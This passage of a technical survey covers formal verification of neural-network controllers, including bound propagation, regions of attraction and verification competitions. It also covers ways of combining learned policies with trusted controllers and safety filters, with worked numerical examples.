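These calculations are easy because the policy is a straight line. A network with two ReLU units can represent the same policy with a limit of 1 on its action:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.4x + 1) + ReLU(0.4x − 1).

The output is −0.4x for deviations up to 2.5 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that. With correct measurements, the state returns to the target from any deviation below 5. At 5, full power only just cancels the plant's growth.

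Suppose engineers want to prove that a state between −4 and 4 stays in that range. The simplest method calculates a range for each part of the formula separately. The term 1.2x is at most 4.8, the first unit's output is at least 0, and the second unit's output is at most 0.6, so x′ is at most 4.8 + 1 − 0 + 0.6 = 6.4. This bound is above 4, too loose to prove the claim, because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first unit outputs 0 only when x is −2.5 or less, and 1.2x is then at most −3.

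Linear bound propagation avoids this by expressing each bound as a function of x. If a ReLU unit's input z can range from l to h, with l negative and h positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the unit's graph. If z cannot change sign, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation.

In the example, setting α = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.4x + 1 for the first unit. The upper bound for the second is 0.075x + 0.3. Substituting both gives

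x′ ≤ 1.2x + 1 − (0.4x + 1) + (0.075x + 0.3) = 0.875x + 0.3,

which is at most 3.8. By symmetry, x′ is at least −3.8, so the interval from −4 to 4 is forward-invariant.

For a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and makes the same substitutions layer by layer until only the state remains. Li and colleagues compare the computation this takes to that of calculating a gradient. Their tool, α,β-CROWN, can treat the policy, the plant and the Lyapunov function as one formula, and it has similar linear bounds for multiplication, sines and other common operations.

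### Splitting a region when the bounds are loose

To prove that the state converges, and not only that it stays in a region, the verifier must show that V falls. Take V = x² and the states between 0.5 and 2, where u is exactly −0.4x. The change in V is (0.8x)² − x², which is at most −0.09 in this range. But the verifier bounds the two terms separately, for example with a line between the end points for the first and a tangent at the midpoint for the second. The resulting upper bound on the change is 0.47, which is too high to show that V falls, so the verifier splits the interval and bounds each part again.

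| States | Upper bound on the change in V | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.47 | Split |
| 1.25 to 2 | −0.42 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 1.25 | 0.05 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.875 | −0.05 | Proved |
| 0.875 to 1.25 | −0.24 | Proved |

This procedure, called branch-and-bound, works because a straight line fits a curve better over a shorter interval. Before splitting, α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample, since a single state where V rises disproves the property being checked. It can then process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown", which does not mean the controller is unsafe. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a region once gives 4 pieces in two dimensions and 64 in six, and halving them all again gives 16 and 4,096.

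Splitting never succeeds at the target because, for states between 0 and h, the same calculation gives an upper bound of h²/4, which is positive however small h is. Verifiers therefore usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target or allow a small tolerance. This can hide a real defect. If a network's output is 0.0001 too high, the state settles at 0.0005 instead of 0, but a proof that leaves out deviations below 0.001 still succeeds.

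In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) note that such a proof can show, under further conditions, that the state ends up near the target, but not that the state converges to the target. In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) cover the region near the target with a separate proof that uses a linear approximation of the system there.

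### From a verified box to a region of attraction

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN work on boxes, in which each variable has its own upper and lower limit. Even if V falls on every step that starts in a box, the state can still leave the box. Suppose V = x² + y² and the box limits x and y to between −1 and 1. A step from (0.95, 0.95) to (1.2, 0.3) lowers V from 1.81 to 1.53 but takes the state outside the box, where the proof no longer applies.

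A state with V below 1 cannot escape in this way, because its next value of V is also below 1 and every such state lies inside the box. The disc V < 1 is therefore a certified region of attraction. More generally, Li and colleagues ask the verifier to show that every state in the box meets one of two conditions:

- V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the proposed region.
- V falls by at least a fraction κ, and the next state is still in the box.

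All states in the box with V below ρ then converge to the target. For the two-unit policy, using V = |x| and a box from −4 to 4 proves convergence for every deviation below 4, although the true limit is 5.

To choose ρ, Ledesma Martin and Pauli take a ring around the verified box that is wide enough to contain every state one step outside it. They set ρ just below the lowest value of V in the ring. They then enlarge the box in stages and verify each new ring, which can extend the certified region without retraining the networks.

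This approach needs a Lyapunov function, which the methods above usually train together with the controller. A regulator checking a supplier's finished controller cannot change it. For a fixed controller, Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, train a reversible network that transforms the state space until a box in the new coordinates looks forward-invariant. They then use α,β-CROWN to check that the system maps the box into itself. Transforming the box back gives a curved forward-invariant set in the original coordinates. Their method found such a set for all 45 of their test systems. The closest existing method, which they had to adapt, found none, but it was designed to adjust the controller during the search, so the comparison mostly shows that it does not suit fixed controllers.

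### Training a controller that can be verified

Most controllers trained only for reward come with no Lyapunov function, and a network can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at every training sample and still violate them between samples. One remedy is to use a search or a verifier to find states where the candidate Lyapunov function does not decrease, add those states to the training data, and retrain until the verifier finds no more.

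Training often fails when both networks start with random weights, because the controller may make the plant unstable before V has a useful shape. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore first train the controller to copy a conventional linear one, then train V for that controller, and only then train the two together. They also use network designs that make V zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights, so the verifier only has to check that V falls.

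Certified training improves the verifier's bounds directly, just as training can improve a reward. This is possible because the bounds change smoothly enough with the networks' weights. Certified training would try to reduce the 0.47 in the table above to below zero instead of only correcting individual states. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, certified training produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

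### How large a system can a verifier handle?

The main public test of these tools is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. Several of the benchmarks concern control, including the four in this table.

| Benchmark | What the tool must prove | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Total time limit (hours) |
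|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | A quadrotor's controller is stable | 6 | 275 | 80 | 0.6 |
| Cersyve | A system stays in a safe set | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 0.3 |
| ACAS Xu | A network gives suitable advice for avoiding other aircraft | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | A linear model stays close to an aircraft-taxiing network | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 15 |

The benchmarks with the larger networks check only single decisions. A proof for ACAS Xu covers the advice that a network gives in a set of situations, not what happens when an aircraft follows that advice repeatedly. The first two benchmarks include the plant's response, but their networks are far smaller than the policies of up to 42 million parameters described earlier. Each LSNC-ReLU problem also covers only a randomly chosen ring of states, so solving one does not certify a whole region of attraction.

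*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the structure of ReLU networks to make stability proofs easier. A Lyapunov function built from ReLU units divides the state space into flat-sided regions and is a linear function plus a constant in each. Its lowest value in a region is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to prove the function is positive there. Its slope is also constant within a region, so the only nonlinear part left to bound is the plant's motion under its controller. Hyperlyve lists all the regions and checks them in parallel.

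The researchers tested Hyperlyve on 13 systems, with a limit of one hour per run. The table shows how long it took to learn and prove a Lyapunov function for four of them.

| System | State variables | Neural controller | Units per layer in V | Regions | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 8, 8 | 37 | 11 |
| Lorenz system, a simple model of convection | 3 | None | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 |
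| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 3,194 |
| Spread of an epidemic | 10 | None | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 |

Hyperlyve succeeded on all 13 systems, compared with 7 for an older tool called Fossil. A two-stage method built on α,β-CROWN succeeded on 3 of the 5 systems the researchers tried it on. The times are averages over successful runs only, so they do not show how often training fails. The largest system with a neural controller had four variables and took 53 minutes, for joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target. The ten-variable result therefore does not show that Hyperlyve can handle a neural controller for a system that large.

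Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking that V is positive and checking that it decreases are both co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Their stability proof also excludes a neighbourhood of the target with a radius of one millionth. They describe a whole box of states as certified, but their tests do not check that trajectories stay in it. The proven region of attraction is therefore only the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside the box.

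### When the controller only has an estimate of the state

A controller that relies on a camera acts on an estimate of the state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) treats the error in that estimate as an adversary. The method divides the state space into a grid and works backwards in time from the failure states. For each state, it calculates how close to failure the worst permitted sequence of errors could bring the system. If the controller is a neural network, α,β-CROWN first bounds the actions it could take for any estimate within the error limits. The calculation then allows any action within those bounds, which can only make the result more cautious.

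In one test, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second while a network used camera images to estimate its distance and angle from the centreline. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated images and proved that the aircraft would stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds if the errors stayed within limits covering 99.68% of those measured. With limits covering 99.7%, the worst errors could take it off the runway, although other settings of the steering rule were still safe.

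The steering rule in this test was a simple formula, and the proof does not cover the vision network. It assumes that the network's errors stay within set limits, which could be wrong in fog or at another airport. Even in familiar conditions, the error would exceed those limits on about one image in 300. If the camera took ten pictures a second with independent errors, there would be a 47% chance of at least one such image in 20 seconds. That would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would no longer apply.

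A second test used a neural controller for a simulated rover whose position estimate became less accurate the longer it drove in the dark. Bounding the network's actions took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the backward calculation took 20 seconds. For a conventional version of the controller, the method found many unsafe states that simulating 10,000 random error sequences from each state had missed. The researchers also used the results to decide when the rover had to switch on its lights.

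For a simpler rover task, Lin and colleagues compared their grid method with NNV 2.0, which follows whole sets of states from step to step. The set of states that NNV 2.0 could not rule out as unsafe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, because its approximations accumulate. The grid method avoids this accumulation but becomes impractical with more variables. With 100 points per dimension, the rover's three state variables and time need 100 million points, and adding two more variables would raise that to a trillion. The grid solution is also a numerical approximation, so the guarantee depends on the grid being fine enough.

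### Differences between the proof and the plant

All these proofs depend on a model of the plant. In LSNC-ReLU, for example, the quadrotor model is a small network trained to approximate the standard equations of motion, so a proof covers that network and not the aircraft.

A proof can allow for some model error if it covers a range of plants. In the scalar example, suppose the growth factor could be anything from 1.1 to 1.3 instead of exactly 1.2. Then |x′| is at most 0.9|x| + 0.04, so the state settles within 0.4 of the target instead of 0.2. If the factor could reach 1.4, the deviation might not shrink at all, even with perfect measurements.

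Hu and colleagues do something similar for a plant whose equations are unknown. They assume its motion is a weighted sum of known functions, estimate the weights from recorded data, and derive conditions that cover every set of weights consistent with the data, allowing for its possible errors. If the real plant has a friction term missing from the list, the proof does not apply.

Numerical precision creates another gap. Verifiers usually treat arithmetic as exact, but a controller rounds its results. In the two-unit example, the next state is at most 3.8 in a set that extends to 4, so tiny rounding errors cannot push it outside. But a property that holds by a margin of only a hundred-millionth could fail in use. A proof about a 32-bit network also does not cover a copy with 2-bit weights, which can run on cheap chips, because the copy is a different function.

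Rounding can make it unclear whether a tool's answer is right. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits slightly, so one tool could correctly prove a property that another had apparently disproved. The 2026 competition required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly. If a counterexample met the output condition only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still earned its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had proved the property.

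The verifier can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but organisers often do not know the right answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks therefore test the verifiers, one with planted, hidden counterexamples and the other with 100 logic puzzles whose answers are known. Yarbrough and colleagues found that an existing tool for listing a network's regions gives wrong results when many boundaries meet at one point. This happens at the target of most ReLU Lyapunov functions, so the fault affects the networks used in stability proofs.

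Checking a proof with a second tool helps only if the two tools do not share a fault. Hyperlyve, the reachability method for neural controllers, the search for forward-invariant sets, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli's verifier all use α,β-CROWN or the bound-propagation method behind it. An error in that shared software could invalidate all their proofs.

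## Can a trusted controller limit the cost of a learned policy's mistakes?

A trusted controller can limit the cost of a learned policy's mistakes, but the limit usually becomes looser as the combined controller relies more on the learned policy. A trusted controller is a conventional or previously verified one with known worst-case behaviour. Pairing it with a learned policy requires no proof about the neural network, so the network can be any size. The guarantees in this section apply only to cost, and keeping the plant's physical state within limits requires a filter on individual actions.

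### Consistency and the robustness bound

A combined controller receives learned advice, usually the action that the learned policy suggests at each step. Its consistency is the competitive ratio it guarantees when the advice is perfect, and its robustness bound is the ratio it guarantees however bad the advice is.

A controller that always follows the advice has a consistency of 1 but may have no finite robustness bound, while for one that ignores the advice, the consistency and robustness bounds are equal. For the data centre, the best conventional algorithm guarantees a ratio of 3.70, so a useful combination would have a consistency well below 3.70 and a robustness bound not far above it.

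Real advice is seldom perfect or arbitrarily bad, so a guarantee is more informative if it also covers the cases in between. For example, it can depend on ρ, the total squared action error divided by the cost of the best plan.

### Three ways to combine the controllers

The first way is to switch between the learned policy and the trusted controller. *Smoothed Online Optimization with Unreliable Predictions* (Rutten, Christianson and colleagues, 2022) studies problems in which changing an action adds a cost proportional to the size of the change. Its algorithm, Adaptive Online Switching, tracks the total cost of following the learned policy's advice since it last switched to that advice. It switches to the trusted controller when one step under that controller, including the moves there and back, would cost less than a chosen fraction δ of that total. If the advice has cost 100 and δ is 0.2,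 the algorithm switches once that step would cost less than 20. It returns to the advice if the trusted controller's cost grows too high by comparison.

Switching between the learned policy and the trusted controller suits equipment with no intermediate settings. Rutten and colleagues simulated a server powered by a wind turbine and six generators, each of which is either on or off. The trusted controller chose the cheapest setting every 15 minutes, ignoring the cost of starting and stopping generators. The learned policy used forecasts for the next ten periods to avoid needless changes. Switching with δ = 0.01 did at least as well as the trusted controller when the forecasts had large random errors, but cost much more than the trusted controller when they had a constant error of about 1 megawatt. Setting δ to 0.1 worked well with both accurate and heavily biased forecasts.

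A weighted combination instead averages the two suggested actions. This works best when costs are convex, because the average then cannot be worse than both actions.

Constrained following uses the advice only within a permitted range. Rutten and colleagues' algorithm for a single continuous action first adjusts the advice to lower its immediate cost, then moves as close to the adjusted advice as the range allows. Suppose the previous action was 0 and the immediate cost of action x is 10 − x, falling to zero at x = 10. With δ = 1, the movement cost must be between a third of the remaining immediate cost and all of it, which permits actions from 2.5 to 5. The algorithm would use adjusted advice of 4 unchanged but replace 9 with 5.

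This algorithm has a consistency of 1 + δ and a robustness bound of 1 + 3/δ + 2/δ². With δ = 1, these are 2 and 6. With δ = 0.5, the permitted range widens to between 1.7 and 6.7, and the guarantees become 1.5 and 15.

### A calibrator for the data centre

For the data centre, Li and colleagues use a weighted combination that they call a calibrator. Each hour it chooses the cut x that minimises

½(x − y)² + 5[λ₁(x − x₋)² + λ₂(x − v)² + λ₃(x − x̃)²].

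The first term is the current cost, where y is the shortage. The other terms keep the cut close to the previous cut x₋, a conventional target v, and the learned action x̃. The target v is the action with the lowest cost for the current hour alone, so here it equals y.

The solution is a weighted average of the previous cut, the shortage and the learned action. The ratio θ = λ₃/λ₁ measures trust in the learned policy. With λ₁ = 1 and θ = 0.3, the best value of λ₂ is 0.174, which gives weights of 64%, 17% and 19%. If the three quantities are 10, 20 and 14, the calibrated cut is 12.5. If the learned policy suggests 100 instead of 14, the calibrated cut is 28.9. The calibrator passes on about a fifth of an error immediately, but it does not cap the error.

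Li and colleagues prove that, with the best λ₂, the competitive ratio is at most

1 + ½[√((1 + βθ/m)² + 4β²/(αm)) − (1 + βθ/m)] + βθρ/2.

As before, m and α are lower limits on the curvature of the hourly cost and the cost of change, respectively. The new constant β is an upper limit on the curvature of the cost of change. For the data centre, m = 1 and α = β = 10. Setting θ = 0 gives the conventional algorithm's ratio of 3.70, and no algorithm without advice can guarantee a lower ratio under the same general assumptions. With θ = 0.3, the bound is 2.74 + 1.5ρ.

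The learned policy alone has a ratio of at least 1 + 10.5ρ, as shown earlier. The table compares these guarantees for several levels of trust.

| Trust θ | Guaranteed ratio | Sure to beat the learned policy alone | Bound beats the conventional one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | ρ above 0.26 | – |
| 0.1 | 3.32 + 0.5ρ | ρ above 0.23 | ρ below 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 2.74 + 1.5ρ | ρ above 0.19 | ρ below 0.64 |
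| 1 | 1.84 + 5ρ | ρ above 0.15 | ρ below 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.20 + 25ρ | Never | ρ below 0.10 |

With θ = 0.3, the calibrator has better worst-case guarantees than either alternative when ρ is between about 0.19 and 0.64, though the order can differ on any particular day. If the best plan for a day costs 100, the upper end of this range is equivalent to a constant error of 1.6 units over 24 hours. The calibrator's consistency is 2.74, but it has no finite robustness bound because its bound grows with ρ.

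### Training with the calibrator in the loop

A calibrator can raise the average cost of a good learned policy because it also changes actions that were already right. Li and colleagues therefore train the network and calibrator together, in a method called EC-L2O (expert-calibrated learning to optimise). For each training day, they calculate the cost of the calibrated actions and adjust the network to reduce it.

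Making this adjustment during training requires the rate at which the calibrated action changes with the learned one. The calibrator solves a convex problem, so Li and colleagues calculate this rate by differentiating the condition that holds at the problem's minimum. At θ = 0.3, raising the learned action by 1 raises the calibrated action by 0.19.

Training only on the cost after calibration may lead the network to exaggerate its suggestions, because it has to change a suggestion by about 5.2 to change the final action by 1. Exaggerated suggestions increase ρ and weaken the guarantee. The training loss therefore combines the cost after calibration with a penalty that applies when the network's own prediction error exceeds a threshold.

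The researchers tested the method in the simulation described earlier. They used data from January and February 2015 for training, March for choosing settings, and the last nine months of that year for testing. They calculated wind and solar output from hourly weather records in the US National Solar Radiation Database, then subtracted it from the grid's shortage. They made 1,400 training sequences of 24 hours each, including some that were artificially varied. The network had three layers of ten units.

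EC-L2O was compared with the conventional algorithm, the network trained alone, and two ways of combining that network with the conventional algorithm: switching between them and using the calibrator.

Both combinations had lower worst ratios than the network alone but much higher average costs. EC-L2O had the lowest average cost of all the practical methods, and its worst ratio was not much above the conventional algorithm's. In the 1% of cases with the highest costs relative to the best plan, it did better than the network alone and about as well as the other combinations.

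EC-L2O beat the same calibrator combined with a separately trained network because its parts were trained together. Its advantage over the network alone probably depends on distribution shift. The test months differed from the training months, and the calibrator's rule does not come from training data. If the two periods had been alike, a large enough and well-trained network might have had the lowest average cost by itself. The study covers only one year of weather, so it does not show how often a shift is large enough for calibration to help.

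### When an error changes the plant's state

In most plants, unlike the data-centre model, a wrong action also affects later states. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Tongxin Li et al., 2021) covers linear plants with quadratic costs, where the advice is a forecast of future disturbances rather than an action.

Take a plant with x′ = 1.2x + u + w, where x is the deviation, u the action and w a disturbance, and let each step cost x² + u². If w is always zero, the best action is −0.79x. With forecasts ŵ₀, ŵ₁, ŵ₂ and so on for the current and later steps, the controller uses

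u = −0.79x − λ(0.66ŵ₀ + 0.27ŵ₁ + 0.11ŵ₂ + …),

where λ is a trust level between 0 and 1. The feedback part, −0.79x, stays the same whatever the forecasts are. Bad forecasts can therefore push the plant off course, but they cannot make the loop unstable.

The next table gives the long-run ratio to the best possible cost when the real disturbance is always 1.

| Trust λ | Forecast of 1 | Forecast of −1 | Forecast of −5 |
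|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 47.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 138.2 |

Tongxin Li and colleagues assume that the forecasts are limited in size. Without such a limit, there is no finite robustness bound for any fixed λ above zero.

They also show that a simple rule scores almost perfectly on the two standard measures, consistency and robustness. The rule follows the forecasts fully until their total error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores them permanently. Its consistency is 1, and over a long run its robustness bound approaches the best ratio possible without forecasts. But after a trivial error, it discards all later forecasts, even good ones. It also has to use the first forecast before anyone can check it, so the guarantee is useful only if the best possible cost is well above zero.

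A more practical version adjusts λ at each step to the value that would have brought the past cost closest to the optimum. If the forecasts are always twice the real disturbance, for example, λ settles at 0.5 and the controller corrects the error completely. The resulting bound levels off as forecast errors grow, but it also has a term that increases when the disturbances and forecasts vary a lot over time.

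### Why mixing two stable controllers can fail

Mixing two controllers with a fixed weight is much riskier when they use different feedback. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that a mixture can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Under mild conditions, for almost any linear controller and any mixing weight, there is a second stable controller that makes the mixture unstable.

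Suppose a plant has two deviations, x and y. Controller A sets the next x to 4y and the next y to zero. Controller B sets the next x to zero and the next y to 4x. From (1, 1), A leads to (4, 0) and then (0, 0), while B leads to (0, 4) and then (0, 0). An equal mixture of the two leads to (2, 2), (4, 4), (8, 8) and so on. Alternating between A and B is worse, because the deviation grows fourfold at every step.

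Tongxin Li and colleagues avoid both problems by only ever lowering the weight on the learned policy. The weight starts at 1 and falls by at least a fixed amount at each step, until the plant reaches its target or the trusted controller has taken over completely. The trusted controller comes from a linear model of the plant, and the stability proof applies only if the dynamics missing from that model are small. For the one-dimensional plant x′ = 1.2x + u + w, where w now stands for the missing dynamics, the proof requires that w change by at most 0.33 per unit change in the state or action.

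Stability here means that the deviation eventually shrinks to zero, but it could still grow large during the handover. If a bad policy doubled the deviation at each of ten steps, for instance, the trusted controller would start with a deviation 1,024 times the original. The bound on the competitive ratio holds only when the learned policy is close to optimal, so the method has no finite robustness bound on cost.

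In a test on electric-vehicle charging, the learned policy was trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. On later days, when working from home had changed charging patterns, the combined controller earned an average reward of 1,951, compared with 1,540 for the learned policy alone. On days before the pandemic, the two did about equally well. In a second test, on balancing a pole, the trusted controller's model had errors of about 50% in mass and length, but the combined controller still stabilised the pole from large starting angles at which two of the learned policies failed.

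### Learning how much to trust the forecasts

If the weight on a learned policy can only fall, a policy that fails briefly and then recovers cannot regain its influence. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) allows confidence to rise again. At each step, the controller blends a learned forecast with a safe default, such as zero disturbance, and uses the blend to plan several steps ahead. It blends only the forecasts, so it avoids mixing two different feedback rules. The method also covers nonlinear plants and limits on states and actions, but it assumes that any action allowed under one possible forecast is allowed under all of them.

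Confidence is a number λ between 0 and 1. If the controller plans k steps ahead, it must wait k steps to measure how accurate the whole forecast was. It then moves λ in the direction that would have reduced the forecast's combined error. The wait splits the learning problem into k interleaved ones, each updated every k steps.

The guarantee contains the term ab/(a + b), where a and b are the total squared errors of the learned forecast and the default, with errors further ahead counting for less. This term never exceeds the smaller of the two errors, so poor learned forecasts can do only limited damage. If b = 100, for example, the term is 0.99 when a = 1 and only 99 when a = 10,000. Two other terms account for the limited planning horizon and the time spent learning λ.

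For linear plants, Li states that a lower bound matching the guarantee up to constant factors holds for any policy. However, the proof starts from the cost of a controller that uses a single mixing weight, so it does not rule out a better result from a different kind of controller, such as one that gives more weight to some sensors' forecasts than to others.

Li tested the method on a simulated robot following a looping path for 200 steps, with forecasts five steps ahead. The forecasts were perfect except in the middle third of the run, when an attack added large errors at two of every five steps. A controller that always trusted the forecasts became unstable. The new method quickly cut the confidence value, λ, to almost zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested. However, the errors in this test were easy to recognise. λ responds only after a delay, so forecasts that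 are accurate for a long time and then suddenly wrong can still do harm before it falls.

### Why value estimates help

Suppose the trusted controller outputs an action of 10 and the learned policy outputs 14. A controller that combines them cannot determine from the actions alone whether choosing 14 would improve performance very little or a great deal. Many learned policies choose their actions by comparing value estimates, which contain this information.

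*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses value estimates in an algorithm called PROP, which follows the learned policy as closely as it can while keeping the final action within a certain distance of the trusted controller's action. The value estimates let PROP set its level of trust in the learned policy during operation, whereas a designer with access only to actions must fix it in advance.

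Value estimates help with this decision because engineers can check them against observed costs. If the estimated cost of the rest of the day is 20 and the next hour costs 3, the new estimate should be about 17 on average. If the new estimate is 25, it is 8 higher than the first one implied. Repeated discrepancies of this kind are evidence that the learned policy is unreliable, even if nobody knows what the best actions would have been.

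The guarantees bound the ratio of the expected cost to the lowest possible expected cost. When PROP sees only the learned policy's actions, putting more trust in that policy lowers PROP's consistency towards 1 but raises its robustness bound in proportion to the size of the action range. Tongxin Li and colleagues show that PROP cannot improve on this trade-off without more information. When PROP also has value estimates, its consistency is 1 and its robustness bound approaches the trusted controller's ratio as the run gets longer.

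This result has demanding conditions. The effects of a deviation must fade once the trusted controller takes over, and every step must have a positive cost. The consistency of 1 also requires the learned values to be accurate, which is harder than choosing the right action. For example, if every value is too high by 5, the values are wrong but still rank the actions correctly.

### What no combination can guarantee

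When the cost of changing an action grows with the square of the change, a controller sometimes cannot both take advantage of good advice and keep a finite robustness bound. Suppose the data centre starts with a cut of zero and the grid has no shortage for 23 hours. The learned policy predicts a shortage of 10 in the last hour. If the prediction is right, the best plan starts cutting early to spread out the change and costs 36.5. Waiting until the last hour costs 45.5, which is 1.25 times as much.

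If the shortage never comes, the best plan is to do nothing, which has zero cost. Any early cut would then make the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the optimal cost infinite. An algorithm with a finite robustness bound therefore cannot cut early, so its consistency is at least 1.25.

Rutten and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the required consistency rises with the steepness of the hourly cost. If the last hour's cost can be arbitrarily steep and the other costs match the data centre's, the required consistency is 3.70, which an algorithm can guarantee while ignoring all advice. Pengfei Li and colleagues use this result to explain why their calibrator has no finite robustness bound.

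Their theory allows arbitrarily steep hourly costs, but the data-centre cost has a fixed curvature. For that cost, the example above rules out only consistencies below 1.25. A calibrator for this data centre might therefore achieve a finite robustness bound and a consistency between 1.25 and 3.70.

If the cost of a change is proportional to its size, an algorithm can achieve both goals, but there is a trade-off between them. For a single continuous action with convex costs, Rutten and colleagues' constrained-following algorithm has a robustness bound of 231 when its consistency is 1.1. They prove that no deterministic algorithm with that consistency can have a bound below 5, which leaves room for a much better algorithm.

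The conflict between consistency and robustness is sharper when costs are not convex. In Rutten and colleagues' model, the hourly cost rises by at least a fixed amount for each unit of distance from its lowest point. A consistency of about 1.5 allows a finite robustness bound if that amount is 0.5, but not if it is 0.2. Even when a finite bound is possible, it grows exponentially as the consistency approaches its limit.

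Memory also matters in these problems, because a rule that uses only the previous action, the current cost and the current advice gains little from advice. Rutten and colleagues prove that when the hourly cost rises slowly, any such rule must have a high consistency if it has a finite robustness bound and treats all directions and scales alike. Adaptive Online Switching avoids this limit by tracking what each controller would have cost.

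### Limiting cost against a baseline at every step

Anytime-competitive reinforcement learning makes a different promise, which these impossibility results do not rule out. Yang, Li and colleagues introduced it in 2023, in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*. The method maximises expected reward while requiring, at every step h of every episode, that

cost so far ≤ (1 + λ) × baseline's cost so far + h × b.

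The baseline is a trusted policy, and the designer chooses λ and b. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning usually limits only the average cost over many episodes, so a single episode can still have a very high cost.

To meet this guarantee, the controller must reserve enough of its allowance to return to the baseline. If its cut in the data centre differs from the baseline's by d, returning in the next hour can exceed that hour's allowance by up to 5(1 + 1/λ)d², or 30d² when λ = 0.2. Suppose the baseline has cost 100 so far and b = 0, so the limit is 120. A controller that has a cost of 105 so far can reserve 15 for its return, so it can follow the learned policy as long as its cut stays within 0.7 units of the baseline's.

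This calculation is possible because the shortage would have been the same under the baseline. In most plants, the baseline would have led to different states, whose costs nobody observes. A guarantee then requires known limits on how sharply costs change with the state and how long the effects of a different action last.

The guarantee is compatible with the impossibility results for two reasons. First, it bounds the cost relative to a baseline policy, not the best plan in hindsight. Second, it does not ensure a cost close to the optimum when the learned policy is good. The earlier limits on consistency still apply, because the guarantee can imply a finite robustness bound. For example, if b = 0 and the baseline has a competitive ratio of 3.70, the combined controller has a ratio of at most 4.44.

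Second, a positive b lets the controller incur some cost even when the best possible cost is zero. In the example with no shortage for 23 hours, the controller could make small early cuts. If the shortage never came, the ratio of its cost to the optimum would be infinite, but its loss over the day would be at most 24b. An operator with a budget may find a limit on that loss more useful than a limit on the ratio.

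The limit rises with the baseline's cost, so it is looser when the baseline performs poorly. If a pump fails and the baseline's cost for the day rises from 100 to 500, the combined controller's cost can reach 600 plus the fixed allowance and still satisfy the guarantee.

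## Can an unsafe action be caught while the system is running?

A safety filter can catch many unsafe actions before they reach the plant, but only if its sensors and model of the plant are accurate enough. It checks each action the policy proposes and, if necessary, makes the smallest change that keeps the next state acceptable. It limits physical quantities such as position, speed or temperature, which a cost guarantee does not.

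For example, in a plant with x′ = x + u and a wall at x = 1, the filter can require every step to leave at least 80% of the remaining distance to the wall. At x = 0.8 the distance is 0.2, so at least 0.16 must remain and u can be at most 0.04. If the policy proposes 0.1, the filter reduces it to 0.04, but it leaves a proposal of 0.03 unchanged. After a step of 0.04, x is 0.84 and the limit is 0.032. The limit shrinks as x approaches the wall, and x never reaches 1 because every step leaves some distance.

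The general rule is

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x),

where h, the control barrier function, is positive in the permitted region and zero at its edge. In the example, h = 1 − x and η = 0.2. The rule makes the permitted region forward-invariant whatever the policy proposes, as long as the actuators can always deliver an action that satisfies it.

If the plant has momentum, the barrier must depend on speed as well as distance. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a valid barrier for a nonlinear plant with limited actuators as the main difficulty of the method.

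### Four kinds of filter

A predictive filter avoids this difficulty by simulating a backup plan, such as braking. If a wall is 42 metres ahead of the same car and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds, the filter lets the car continue for one step, because the car can still stop in the 40 metres that remain. Another step would leave only 38 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the filter applies the brakes at the next check.

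How often the filter interferes depends on which plans it checks. Kim and colleagues simulated three filters on a robot in a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor and twice as fast as the robot repeatedly passed through, and the robot's backup plan was to hide in a side pocket. One filter built a barrier from this plan. Another, model predictive shielding, checked whether the robot could follow its original controller for one step and then retreat. The third, gatekeeper, also checked whether it could retreat later.

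| Filter | Time under the original controller | Reached the goal | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier | 28.8% | No | 10.3 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 |
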